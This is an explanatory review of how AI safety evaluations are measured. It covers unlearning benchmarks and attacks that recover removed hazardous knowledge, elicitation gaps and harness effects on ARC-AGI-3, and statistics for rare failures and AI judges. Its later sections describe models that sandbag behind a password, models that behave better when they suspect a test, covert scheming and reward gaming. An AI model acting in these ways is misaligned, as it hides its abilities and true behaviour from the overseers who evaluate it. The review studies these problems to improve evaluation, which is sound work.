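Developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model usually aim to bring its score on tests of that knowledge down to the guessing rate. They report the fall in accuracy on the material they want to remove, which should be large, and the change on material they want to keep, which should be close to zero. Some researchers also compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the dangerous material.

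### How WMDP and TOFU score unlearning

WMDP, a benchmark from 2024, consists of harmless four-option questions that experts wrote as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of subjects such as virology and hacking. MMLU, a much broader test of academic knowledge, usually measures how much other knowledge the model has kept after unlearning.

The team that created WMDP also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text while holding it steady on other text. According to published figures reprinted in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026), RMU lowered the accuracy of a small model, Zephyr-7B, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027, posted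 in August 2026) measured a fall from 65.9% to 31.7% on the biology questions for the same released model. In both subjects, RMU removed about 83% of the model's margin over guessing.

The TOFU benchmark tests unlearning on facts that no model could have learned elsewhere. Researchers fine-tune a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then try to make it forget some of those authors. They compare it with a second model that was fine-tuned without the authors to be forgotten. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference in how strongly the two models prefer true answers to false ones. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. But the p-value also depends on the number of questions, so the same imperfect unlearning looks more complete when the test has fewer questions.

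### Suppressed answers

A score at chance may mean only that unlearning has blocked the route from a plain question to the answer.

Diamant and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to two small models and then attacked the resulting models. Their most effective attack used the model's parameters to search for text that made the right answer more likely when placed before a question. The table gives their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on WMDP biology. The last column covers 100 safe questions on closely related biology.

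| Method | Plain questions | Strongest attack | MMLU | Related safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.1% | not tested | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look equally successful on plain questions. But under attack, the SimNPO model recovered most of what it had apparently lost, while the RMU model recovered almost nothing.

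The RMU model may have resisted the attack because it had become bad at answering biology questions of any kind. It also scored close to chance on the safe biology questions and lost 20 points on MMLU. Diamant and colleagues chose the settings for Llama, and better ones might have done less damage. The Zephyr model that RMU's creators released kept nearly all of its MMLU score, and its accuracy under attack rose only from 31.7% to 36.4%. But its accuracy on the related safe questions fell from 98% to 47%, a drop of about ten times the standard error. MMLU has too few questions close to the removed subject to show this kind of damage. GPT-5.2 wrote the safe questions, and no human expert checked the biology ones.

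Some of the chance-level scores look more like a problem with the answer format than a loss of knowledge. When Diamant and colleagues put example questions and answers before the safe biology questions, four of the five unlearned Llama models scored exactly 25 out of 100 with either of two sets of examples. Random guessing would have made those eight scores vary by about 4 points. The identical scores suggest that each model gave the same letter every time and that the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

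An attack can also lower a score. A Zephyr model unlearned with SimNPO answered 45.6% of the plain biology questions correctly and 41.4% under the strongest attack. An evaluator should therefore take the highest score from all the tests, including the plain one.

### Retraining to see what returns

In a relearning test, the evaluator briefly retrains the unlearned model on a small part of the removed material and then measures how much of the rest returns. A few examples should do little to restore facts they don't contain if the knowledge is gone, but may bring all of it back at once if unlearning only suppressed it.

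The result is easiest to compare across models as a normalised recovery score:

recovery = (p_t − p_0) / (p_original − p_0)

Here p_0 is the unlearned model's score before retraining, p_t is its score after t steps of retraining, and p_original is the model's score before unlearning. If unlearning lowered a score from 64% to 27% and retraining raised it to 50%, recovery is 23/37, or 62%. Correcting for guessing would not change this figure, because it rescales the numerator and denominator equally. But if unlearning barely lowered the score, the denominator is small and the result is very noisy.

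The main difficulty is telling whether retraining recovers knowledge left in the model or teaches it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) addressed this by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They retrained each unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from the model's original training, all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, failed this test, because the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. The uncertainty in each accuracy was at most about 5.5 points.

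That 88% somewhat overstates the recovery because the ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had recovered nothing would still have a ratio of 42%, and a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score. Even so, most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

Two control experiments make the result more convincing. In one, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them using only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. In the other, a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining. That is a little above chance, perhaps because Deeb and Roger reported the best of many retraining settings.

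When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied ordinary unlearning, two of the three methods had ratios below 35%, about what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get. Unlearning methods may therefore look more robust on facts taught by fine-tuning than on knowledge from original training. This is a concern for TOFU, where all the facts come from fine-tuning, although Deeb and Roger tested only one such dataset.

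*PrivUn* (2026), a larger comparison, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on news and on emails from the energy company Enron, then applied 19 unlearning methods to personal details in the emails. They asked each model for the details directly, and again after retraining it on 50 examples.

| Model | Details revealed when asked | After retraining | Passes over the 50 examples |
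|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 10 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 3 |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 10 |

Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, and NPO, a gentler version of it, both looked nearly perfect until the retraining. With the original model's 14.5% as p_original, the formula gives a recovery of 400% for NPO. Retraining evidently taught every model, including the original, how to answer this kind of question. Even the model that had never seen the emails reached 13%, perhaps because many work addresses follow a pattern. A fairer scale therefore runs from this model's score after retraining to the original's score after retraining. On that scale, NPO had recovered 92% of the knowledge and RMU 11%. As in the tests by Diamant and colleagues, RMU resisted retraining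 but damaged the model, whose score on questions about the news fell from 27.4 to 8.4.

Four of the 19 methods made the model reveal more personal details than before, even without retraining. All four trained the model on substitute answers, such as wrong details or "I don't know". The worst raised the share of details revealed from 14.5% to 40.7%.

### How much the starting model matters

In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (October 2025), Lanyon, Finke and colleagues examined how much the result of unlearning depends on the starting model. Researchers commonly train one model and run the unlearning method on it several times. These runs vary the unlearning seed (the random choices made during unlearning) but not the training seed that produced the starting model.

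Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers on each dataset, identical except for the training seed, and unlearned a class of images from each classifier ten times. With I training seeds and J unlearning runs for each, the variance of the average result is:

(σ_train² + σ_unlearn²/J) / I

Repeating unlearning from the same starting model reduces only the error that comes from unlearning seeds. For the UNSIR method, accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 6.2 points across training seeds and 4.8 points across unlearning seeds. A researcher with one starting model and ten unlearning runs would report a standard error of 1.5 points, but the real error for a claim about the method would be about 6.4. Some methods are deterministic, so repeated runs from one starting model give identical results and the reported error would be zero. For a deterministic version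 of one such method, the standard deviation across training seeds was about 21 points, although Lanyon and colleagues had corrected the method's code without retuning it.

Errors of this size could easily reverse the ranking of two methods that differ by only a few points, though Lanyon and colleagues do not show the ranking reversing from one seed to another.

The recommended number of training seeds depends heavily on the method. To estimate accuracy on the forgotten class to within 1 point, a researcher would need on average 184 training seeds for UNSIR, with three unlearning runs each, but only 12 for a method called Bad Teacher, with four runs each. For a third method, which relabels the unwanted images at random, one training seed was enough because the results hardly varied. Extra unlearning runs are most useful when training a new model is expensive and the unlearning runs vary a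 lot. Researchers don't know these variances in advance, so they first need to run a pilot with several training seeds.

Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small check on TOFU with five training seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, individual seeds covered nearly the full range of possible scores for both forgetting and general usefulness. The spread in forgetting is hard to interpret because the score is a p-value, which would scatter evenly between 0 and 1 even if unlearning worked perfectly every time. This does not explain the spread in usefulness. Each starting model had only one unlearning run, so the check cannot separate the effect of the training seed from that of the unlearning seed.

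Other differences are much more stable. Tang and Khanna's CLReg method (January 2026) pushes the model's internal representations of unwanted material away from those of material it should keep. They added it to SimNPO and scored the results on TOFU with a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness that runs from 0 to 1. In runs with three different seeds, the score rose from 0.688 to 0.785, 0.692 to 0.795 and 0.691 to 0.791. The average gain of 0.100 is about thirty times its standard deviation across seeds. Even with only three seeds, the 95% interval is about 0.093 to 0.107.

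However, all three seeds appear to have started from the same public model, so in Lanyon and colleagues' terms they are unlearning seeds. Tang and Khanna's other results suggest that the set-up matters more than the seed. With the same size of model, the gain was 0.073 in their main experiment and 0.083 in another. With a larger model, it was 0.039 in the main experiment. The direction of the gain is well supported, but the narrow interval describes only one set-up. Tang and Khanna also picked CLReg's settings from 20 combinations, which could favour a lucky result, but seed noise is so small that this would add only about 0.01 to the gain.

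A stable difference can still partly measure the wrong thing. With CLReg at its standard strength, answers about the forgotten authors became repetitive and often incoherent, and any text that does not reproduce the old answer raises the combined score. At a lower strength, the answers stayed as coherent as SimNPO's and the gain was still 0.078, so incoherence explains at most a small part of the gain.

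CLReg also slowed relearning. Within 32 steps of retraining on 40 of the 400 forgotten examples, the model unlearned with SimNPO alone had recovered 53% of what it had lost. Adding CLReg reduced average recovery over the whole retraining curve from about 0.33 to 0.23, with a reduction for every seed. But by 64 steps the curves with and without CLReg had converged.

### Which model should the unlearned one resemble?

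Unlearning traditionally aims for a model that behaves as if its developer had trained it from scratch without the unwanted data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that such retraining is generally infeasible for large language models and adopts a looser goal, that the model should no longer remember the unwanted content and should keep everything else.

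*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, October 2025) argues that the traditional goal of retrain equivalence is not well defined for many methods. Developers train language models in stages, and the same stages in a different order produce a different model. An unlearning method that uses only the unwanted data and ignores this history cannot bring models trained in different orders to the same target.

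Yu and colleagues proved this for gradient ascent on a simple linear model. Suppose two models have learned the same datasets in opposite orders, so their parameters differ slightly. Part of that difference affects their answers to the unwanted questions, and each step of gradient ascent multiplies that part by a factor greater than one. The models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and after enough steps at most one of the two models can be close to any given retrained model.

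They found similar behaviour in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on four datasets in four different orders, then used the same method each time to make them unlearn one dataset, which consisted of safety training. The resulting change in accuracy on mathematics problems differed by more than 20 points depending on the order. Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the dataset being unlearned last.

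The reference model also depends on the order of training. If two developers removed the same dataset and retrained on the rest in different orders, they would get different reference models, so the distance to the retrained model depends on which one the evaluator builds. An evaluator who knows the order can keep it fixed, as far as the budget allows. The proof also doesn't cover methods such as RMU that use data the model should keep.

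Most safety claims require only that the unlearned model lack usable dangerous knowledge, not that it exactly match a retrained model. A model that has never seen the material is useful mainly as a control in relearning tests, as in the Enron experiment. An evaluator could use several such controls and report how much they vary.

### Harder access and filtered training data

Unlearning that fails to remove knowledge may still be useful. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, and they ask researchers to state whether a method is meant to remove knowledge or make it harder to access.

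Diamant and colleagues' results partly support this defence. OrthoGrad's accuracy on the biology questions rose to 62.5% when the attacker could use the model's parameters, but two conversation-only attacks left it at 24.7%. Unlearning might therefore meaningfully protect a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The protection is not dependable, because a conversational attack raised the accuracy of a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM from 26.6% to 54.1%. Chen and colleagues add that customers can sometimes fine-tune a closed model through the company's own service. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can retrain the model, and 50 examples may be enough.

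Developers can also remove the material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a small classifier late in training to keep some harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

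The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. However, their unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP biology, so the experiment covers a small model with modest knowledge of the subject. The filtered models could also still use dangerous material supplied in the prompt or by a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with such material.

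Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, November 2026) went further by actively suppressing a subject while training on filtered data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and interleaved ordinary training with gradient ascent on medical text. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's predictions of unseen medical text. Unlike a fall in test accuracy, this ratio directly measures how much more fine-tuning text an attacker would need, but a model that predicts medical text well may still not give usable medical answers.

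## Elicitation gaps

Attacks on an unlearned model bring out knowledge that plain questions miss. Models that haven't undergone unlearning can also do more than a default test shows. The true elicitation gap depends on the best possible method, but an evaluator can measure it only with the best method tried so far. Apart from noise, the measured gap is therefore a lower bound. A large measured gap shows that the default test missed something, but a small one may mean either that the default test was good or that the evaluator's methods were poor.

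A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do only for people who could get that result themselves. A team of engineers with access to the model's parameters may get more out of it than amateurs with an ordinary subscription ever could. If the safety claim is about those amateurs, the engineers' result is not a lower bound on what the amateurs can do with the model.

Noise can also inflate the measured gap. Suppose five prompting methods each truly raise a score by 4 points, while a method nobody has tried would raise it by 15. If each of the five scores has an independent standard error of 3 points, the best of them will appear to add about 7.5 points on average, because the top score is likely to have benefited from chance (the winner's curse). That overstates the method's effect but is still only half the true gap of 15. Retesting the method on new questions would bring the estimate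 down to about 4 points, which is more accurate for that method but further from the true gap.

The gap also depends on the default score. If two evaluators both reach a top score of 60%, one with a default score of 52% will report a gap of 8 points, and one with a default score of 40% will report a gap of 20.

### How each method moves the score

Evaluators can use the prompt to show a model what they want, by including examples, a clearer answer format or an instruction to keep going. They can also give it tools to run code, search the internet or keep notes, so it can check its work and handle longer tasks.

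A larger sampling budget lets the model reason at greater length or make more attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance per attempt becomes 65% over ten attempts. Extra attempts help only someone who can recognise a success. A hacker can see whether an exploit works, but a novice may not know which of ten laboratory protocols is correct.

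Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the results depend heavily on who does it. In one experiment, AI agents had ten hours and one graphics processor to train small base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. But across all the benchmarks, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the companies' own tuned models. Fine-tuning may also teach a model a skill it did not have, as in relearning tests, but this hardly matters to a safety claim if an attacker could do the same training.

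Because these methods take different amounts of work and computation, a gap means little unless evaluators report the tokens and attempts allowed per task, the tools, the training examples and the staff time. Far more remains untried when an 8-point gap is found after one afternoon of writing prompts than when the same gap is found after six months of work.

### METR's agents in 2024

METR (2024) measured how much successive improvements raised GPT-4's success rate on 195 tasks, including programming, general questions and rough numerical estimates. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded on 30% with the same basic agent software. METR then improved the software, added tools and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step, which raised the success rate to 38%.

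METR attributes a gain of 26 points to OpenAI's work and 8 to its own, and says its own gain is not statistically significant. The two scores used to calculate METR's gain each had a 95% interval of about ±6 points. If they came from separate samples, the interval for the difference would be −0.5 to 16.5 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, however, so a paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval, perhaps one that excludes zero. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, but it also expected "substantial headroom to remain".

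Several features of the study could have distorted these numbers. METR favoured tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents, which may have inflated all the differences. It spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so OpenAI's 26 points are probably an overestimate. METR's 8 points may be an underestimate, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service and did not try some obvious techniques. Elicitation can also lower performance. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

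The 8-point gain is now mainly of historical interest. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* takes METR's result as some evidence that even the best agent software from three years later would not have changed the results drastically. The commenter also sees the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a sign that better training could still add a lot. But on at least one benchmark, software alone has since added far more than 8 points.

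### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores how efficiently they solve them compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

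ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that its official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. It now publishes both kinds of score. Its standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run:

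| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |

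The gap for this model ranges from 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort setting. The adapted setup with no reasoning effort beat the standard setup at maximum effort by 34 points.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. The best scores with the two setups were 37 points apart for GPT-6 Astra and 30 points apart for GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted score had almost no room to rise, so the gap had to shrink when the standard score improved. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that the newer model has less hidden ability.

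The setup can change which model scores highest. Faisal gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest standard score, 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But in ARC Prize's *Results*, Fable 5.2 scores 97.72% and GPT-6.2 scores 100%. Those figures appear to come from adapted setups, because the table's 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapted score Faisal reports, not its standard score of 49.8%.

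The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the harness, the software around the model. That complaint is fair when comparing models under identical conditions, but a safety claim is about what people can do with the model, and they get its software too. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. If it had taken those products as the default, it would have reported no gap from these settings, which is another reason to publish both scores with their conditions.

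### Reading a score-against-budget curve

An evaluator can publish a curve for each method instead of a single gap, showing the score at, for example, each doubling of the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the highest score underestimates what someone with a larger budget could achieve.

A plateau in scores shows that more of one resource, such as effort, adds little with one method, but another method may have a much higher plateau. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra gained 16 points from medium to high effort, then 4.5 and 3.4 points from the next two increases. Those scores alone might suggest a plateau somewhere in the 60s, but the model scored 98.6% with the adapted setup at the same maximum effort.

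The curve may also flatten because the test has no hard questions left, as with the adapted setup, or because the agent stops early. In one experiment, agents had to learn an AI judge's preferences by requesting labels from it. Better prompting and a procedure for handing the work over roughly doubled the score at every budget, partly because agents at the larger budget kept working far longer.

The horizontal axis should show tokens, money or attempts rather than reasoning-effort settings, because a higher setting doesn't always cost more. GPT-6 Astra's runs at maximum effort cost less than its runs with no reasoning. A logarithmic axis is usually best, because a steady gain from each doubling would look like a plateau on a linear axis. If every doubling of tokens adds 4 points, going from 1 million to 2 million adds 4 points, but going from 10 million to 11 million adds only about half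 a point.

METR let its 2024 agents use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution would need, and their success rates had levelled off by then. It calculated the scores for smaller budgets afterwards, by checking which tasks each agent had finished within each budget. The agents were not told about any limit, so an agent told it had only 50,000 tokens might plan differently and score higher than METR calculated for that budget.

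### Missing conditions in published results

Many academic papers do not state basic test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts said whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the evaluation. About half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

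A paper that doesn't report its settings may still have used good ones, so these percentages measure disclosure, not the size of elicitation gaps. Gringras and Salahshoor's "publication elicitation gap" is also broader, because it includes testing old or cheap models. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available one on Epoch AI's capability index. For the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points, so the direction of the lag is more certain than its size. Gringras and Salahshoor also multiply several factors to give an example of a badly set-up test that captures about 12% of the best available performance. But four of those factors come from comparisons that changed both the model and the setting, so the 12% is not an estimate of an elicitation gap.

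Company reports can describe test conditions in detail and still leave doubt about whether the model had enough time and computing resources. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. In September 2026, outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that this was probably correct, but suspected weak elicitation in one automated test of modelling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the test, and the model had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and one million tokens.

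The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. They priced a million tokens at $50 and an hour of an expert's time at $150 to $250. Those prices alone give a ratio between 6 and 15, so the estimate is rough. A difference in cost doesn't show that the model would have scored higher with more tokens, particularly if it rarely reached the limit. The reviewers sensibly asked Anthropic to raise the token budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current one.

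Anthropic relied mostly on human experts who probed the model's judgement and ideas, so more tokens would not settle the main question. The reviewers thought there might have been fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its conclusion on these weapons before release.

### Models that underperform on purpose

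If a model deliberately hides an ability (sandbagging), both its default score and the measured gap could be too low. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting did not reliably restore the hidden ability. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging.

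The method requires training on correct answers, which may not exist for the most dangerous tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for its own reasons.

Their study cannot be used to estimate a detection rate. It had one team of detectors and ten models, only four of which were sandbagging. Even if a method had caught all four, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate would run from 51% to 100%. The opposing team also designed the models to be hard to classify, so they were not a random sample of any population.

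### A margin for later elicitation

A developer who claims that a model will stay below a danger threshold has to allow for methods that people discover after the test. The claim then requires:

best score on a retest + allowance for noise + margin for later elicitation < threshold

According to METR, a model may become more capable after an evaluation because the developer improves it before the next one, or because malicious or reckless outsiders do, especially if they steal its parameters. If the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer retests it every three months, the safety margin needs to cover about three months of progress, plus the time it takes to respond.

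One way to estimate the margin is to retest old models. Suppose six earlier models gained 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12 points on the same test when the developer retried them a year after release with the best methods then known. The average gain is 6.5 points, but a margin of 6.5 would be too small about half the time. The developer needs an upper limit for the gain of one new model, which is:

average + t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

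Here s is the standard deviation of the past gains (3.4 points), n is the number of models, and t is 2.02 for a one-sided 95% limit from six models. The margin comes to about 14 points. This assumes the gains are roughly normally distributed and the new model resembles the old ones. Six models are too few to check either assumption. If the new model starts much closer to the test's floor or ceiling, the same gain in points may be a poor forecast.

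An unexpected gain can also be larger than any in the record. OpenAI published its two ARC-AGI-3 settings less than three weeks after ARC Prize listed its first scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they added 25 points on the public games. A margin of 14 points would have been too small. OpenAI could have avoided this surprise by testing the model with the settings of its own products, so evaluators should add a margin after a thorough search for better methods, not in place of one.

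In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel propose expressing gains as equivalent increases in training computation instead of points. If a new tool improves a model as much as five times the training computation would have, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. A developer who expects gains of that size could check whether a model trained with five times the computation stays below the threshold. This measure would make gains on different benchmarks easier to compare, but it relies on knowing how scores rise with computation. Eli and Joel also say their draft contains a lot of guesswork.

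Retesting is much less useful once a developer has published a model's parameters, because the developer cannot take back the copies. The margin would then have to cover every elicitation method anyone finds for as long as the model remains dangerous, and a few years of past gains are not enough to justify a specific margin.

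## Effects of safety training on measured behaviour

Safety training aims to change how a model behaves, unlike elicitation, which aims to bring out what it can do. Evaluators usually measure the effect of training by running the model through the same scenarios before and after, then taking the difference between the rates of bad behaviour. If they chose the scenarios because the earlier version had failed in them, regression to the mean can inflate the apparent improvement. Even with fairly chosen scenarios, the behaviour may be too rare to measure, and training may change how well the test works.

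### Counting rare failures

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, it will get through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit after a clean test is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is approximately:

upper limit = 3 / n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The Wilson interval gives 0.38% because it is two-sided. At 0.3%, a model with a million conversations a day could still misbehave in 3,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure.

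GPT-5.4's "calculator hacking" occurred at a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns. At that rate, about 70% of random samples of 1,000 turns would contain no case of it.

To detect a difference between two low rates with 80% power, an evaluator needs this many independent trials of each model:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% rate takes about 1,050 trials per model, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% takes about 10,600. The normal approximation behind these figures is unreliable with so few failures, but an exact test with 1,050 trials per model still has about 78% power. The size of the improvement would remain very uncertain. If the model failed ten times before training and once after, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 1.3 to 78.

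All these figures assume independent trials. If 1,000 clean trials consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the upper limit is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

### Suspicion of being tested

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the cases it takes for real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share s of the trials, then:

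observed rate = (1 − s) × rate when it takes the case for real + s × rate when it suspects a test

A model might misbehave in 20% of the cases it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 10% of the time before safety training, the observed rate of misbehaviour is 18%. If it suspects a test 50% of the time afterwards, the observed rate is 10%. The developer would report that safety training had nearly halved misbehaviour, although the model would still misbehave in 20% of the cases it believes are real.

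Psychologists would describe this as a failure of measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Here, the two versions of the model have the same disposition but different expected scores. Running more trials would make the estimate of the 8-point difference more precise, but the difference would still be misleading.

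Some training increases evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals), trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions such as hiding rule-breaking. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said that some of this alignment training had at least doubled evaluation awareness. In a larger reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results, awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

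We can use the formula to estimate how much of an improvement such changes could explain. If a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, the observed rate is proportional to 1 − s, so a rise in suspicion from 2% to 20.6% would lower the observed rate by only 19%. Suspicion would have to rise from, say, 10% to 91% to produce a tenfold fall by itself. Doubling awareness from a low level therefore can't explain a very large fall in covert actions, unless the models often recognise tests without mentioning it.

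Models may well recognise tests without saying so. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Opus 5 rarely voiced suspicion but could usually identify a test when asked. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely voiced awareness in its tests, and treats those counts as only a lower bound. The count also depends on how awareness is defined. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measured separately whether an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing, suspected a safety evaluation or suspected a social engineering attack.

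An evaluator might try to solve the problem by comparing only the trials in which the model voices no suspicion. In the example, this gives the correct rate of 20% for both versions if they always voice their suspicions. If they voice only half of them, the rates are 18.9% before training and 13.3% after, so about 70% of the false improvement remains.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that it voiced less awareness of being tested, which made misaligned actions more likely in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming*. But *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. These results may be compatible, since unvoiced suspicion could affect behaviour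 more than voiced suspicion.

Adjusting internal activity could also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to awareness. Hua and colleagues tested the technique on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they knew the correct result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the adjustment moved the model's behaviour towards what it does in real use. An evaluator with access to a model's internals could apply the same adjustment before and after safety training and check whether the improvement remains. Without such a check, some evaluators may decline to draw a conclusion. One outside evaluator refused to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

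### Errors by the AI judge

Many studies use another AI model to decide which answers count as misbehaviour. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real misbehaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it doesn't flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the rate that an imperfect judge will report on average:

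observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

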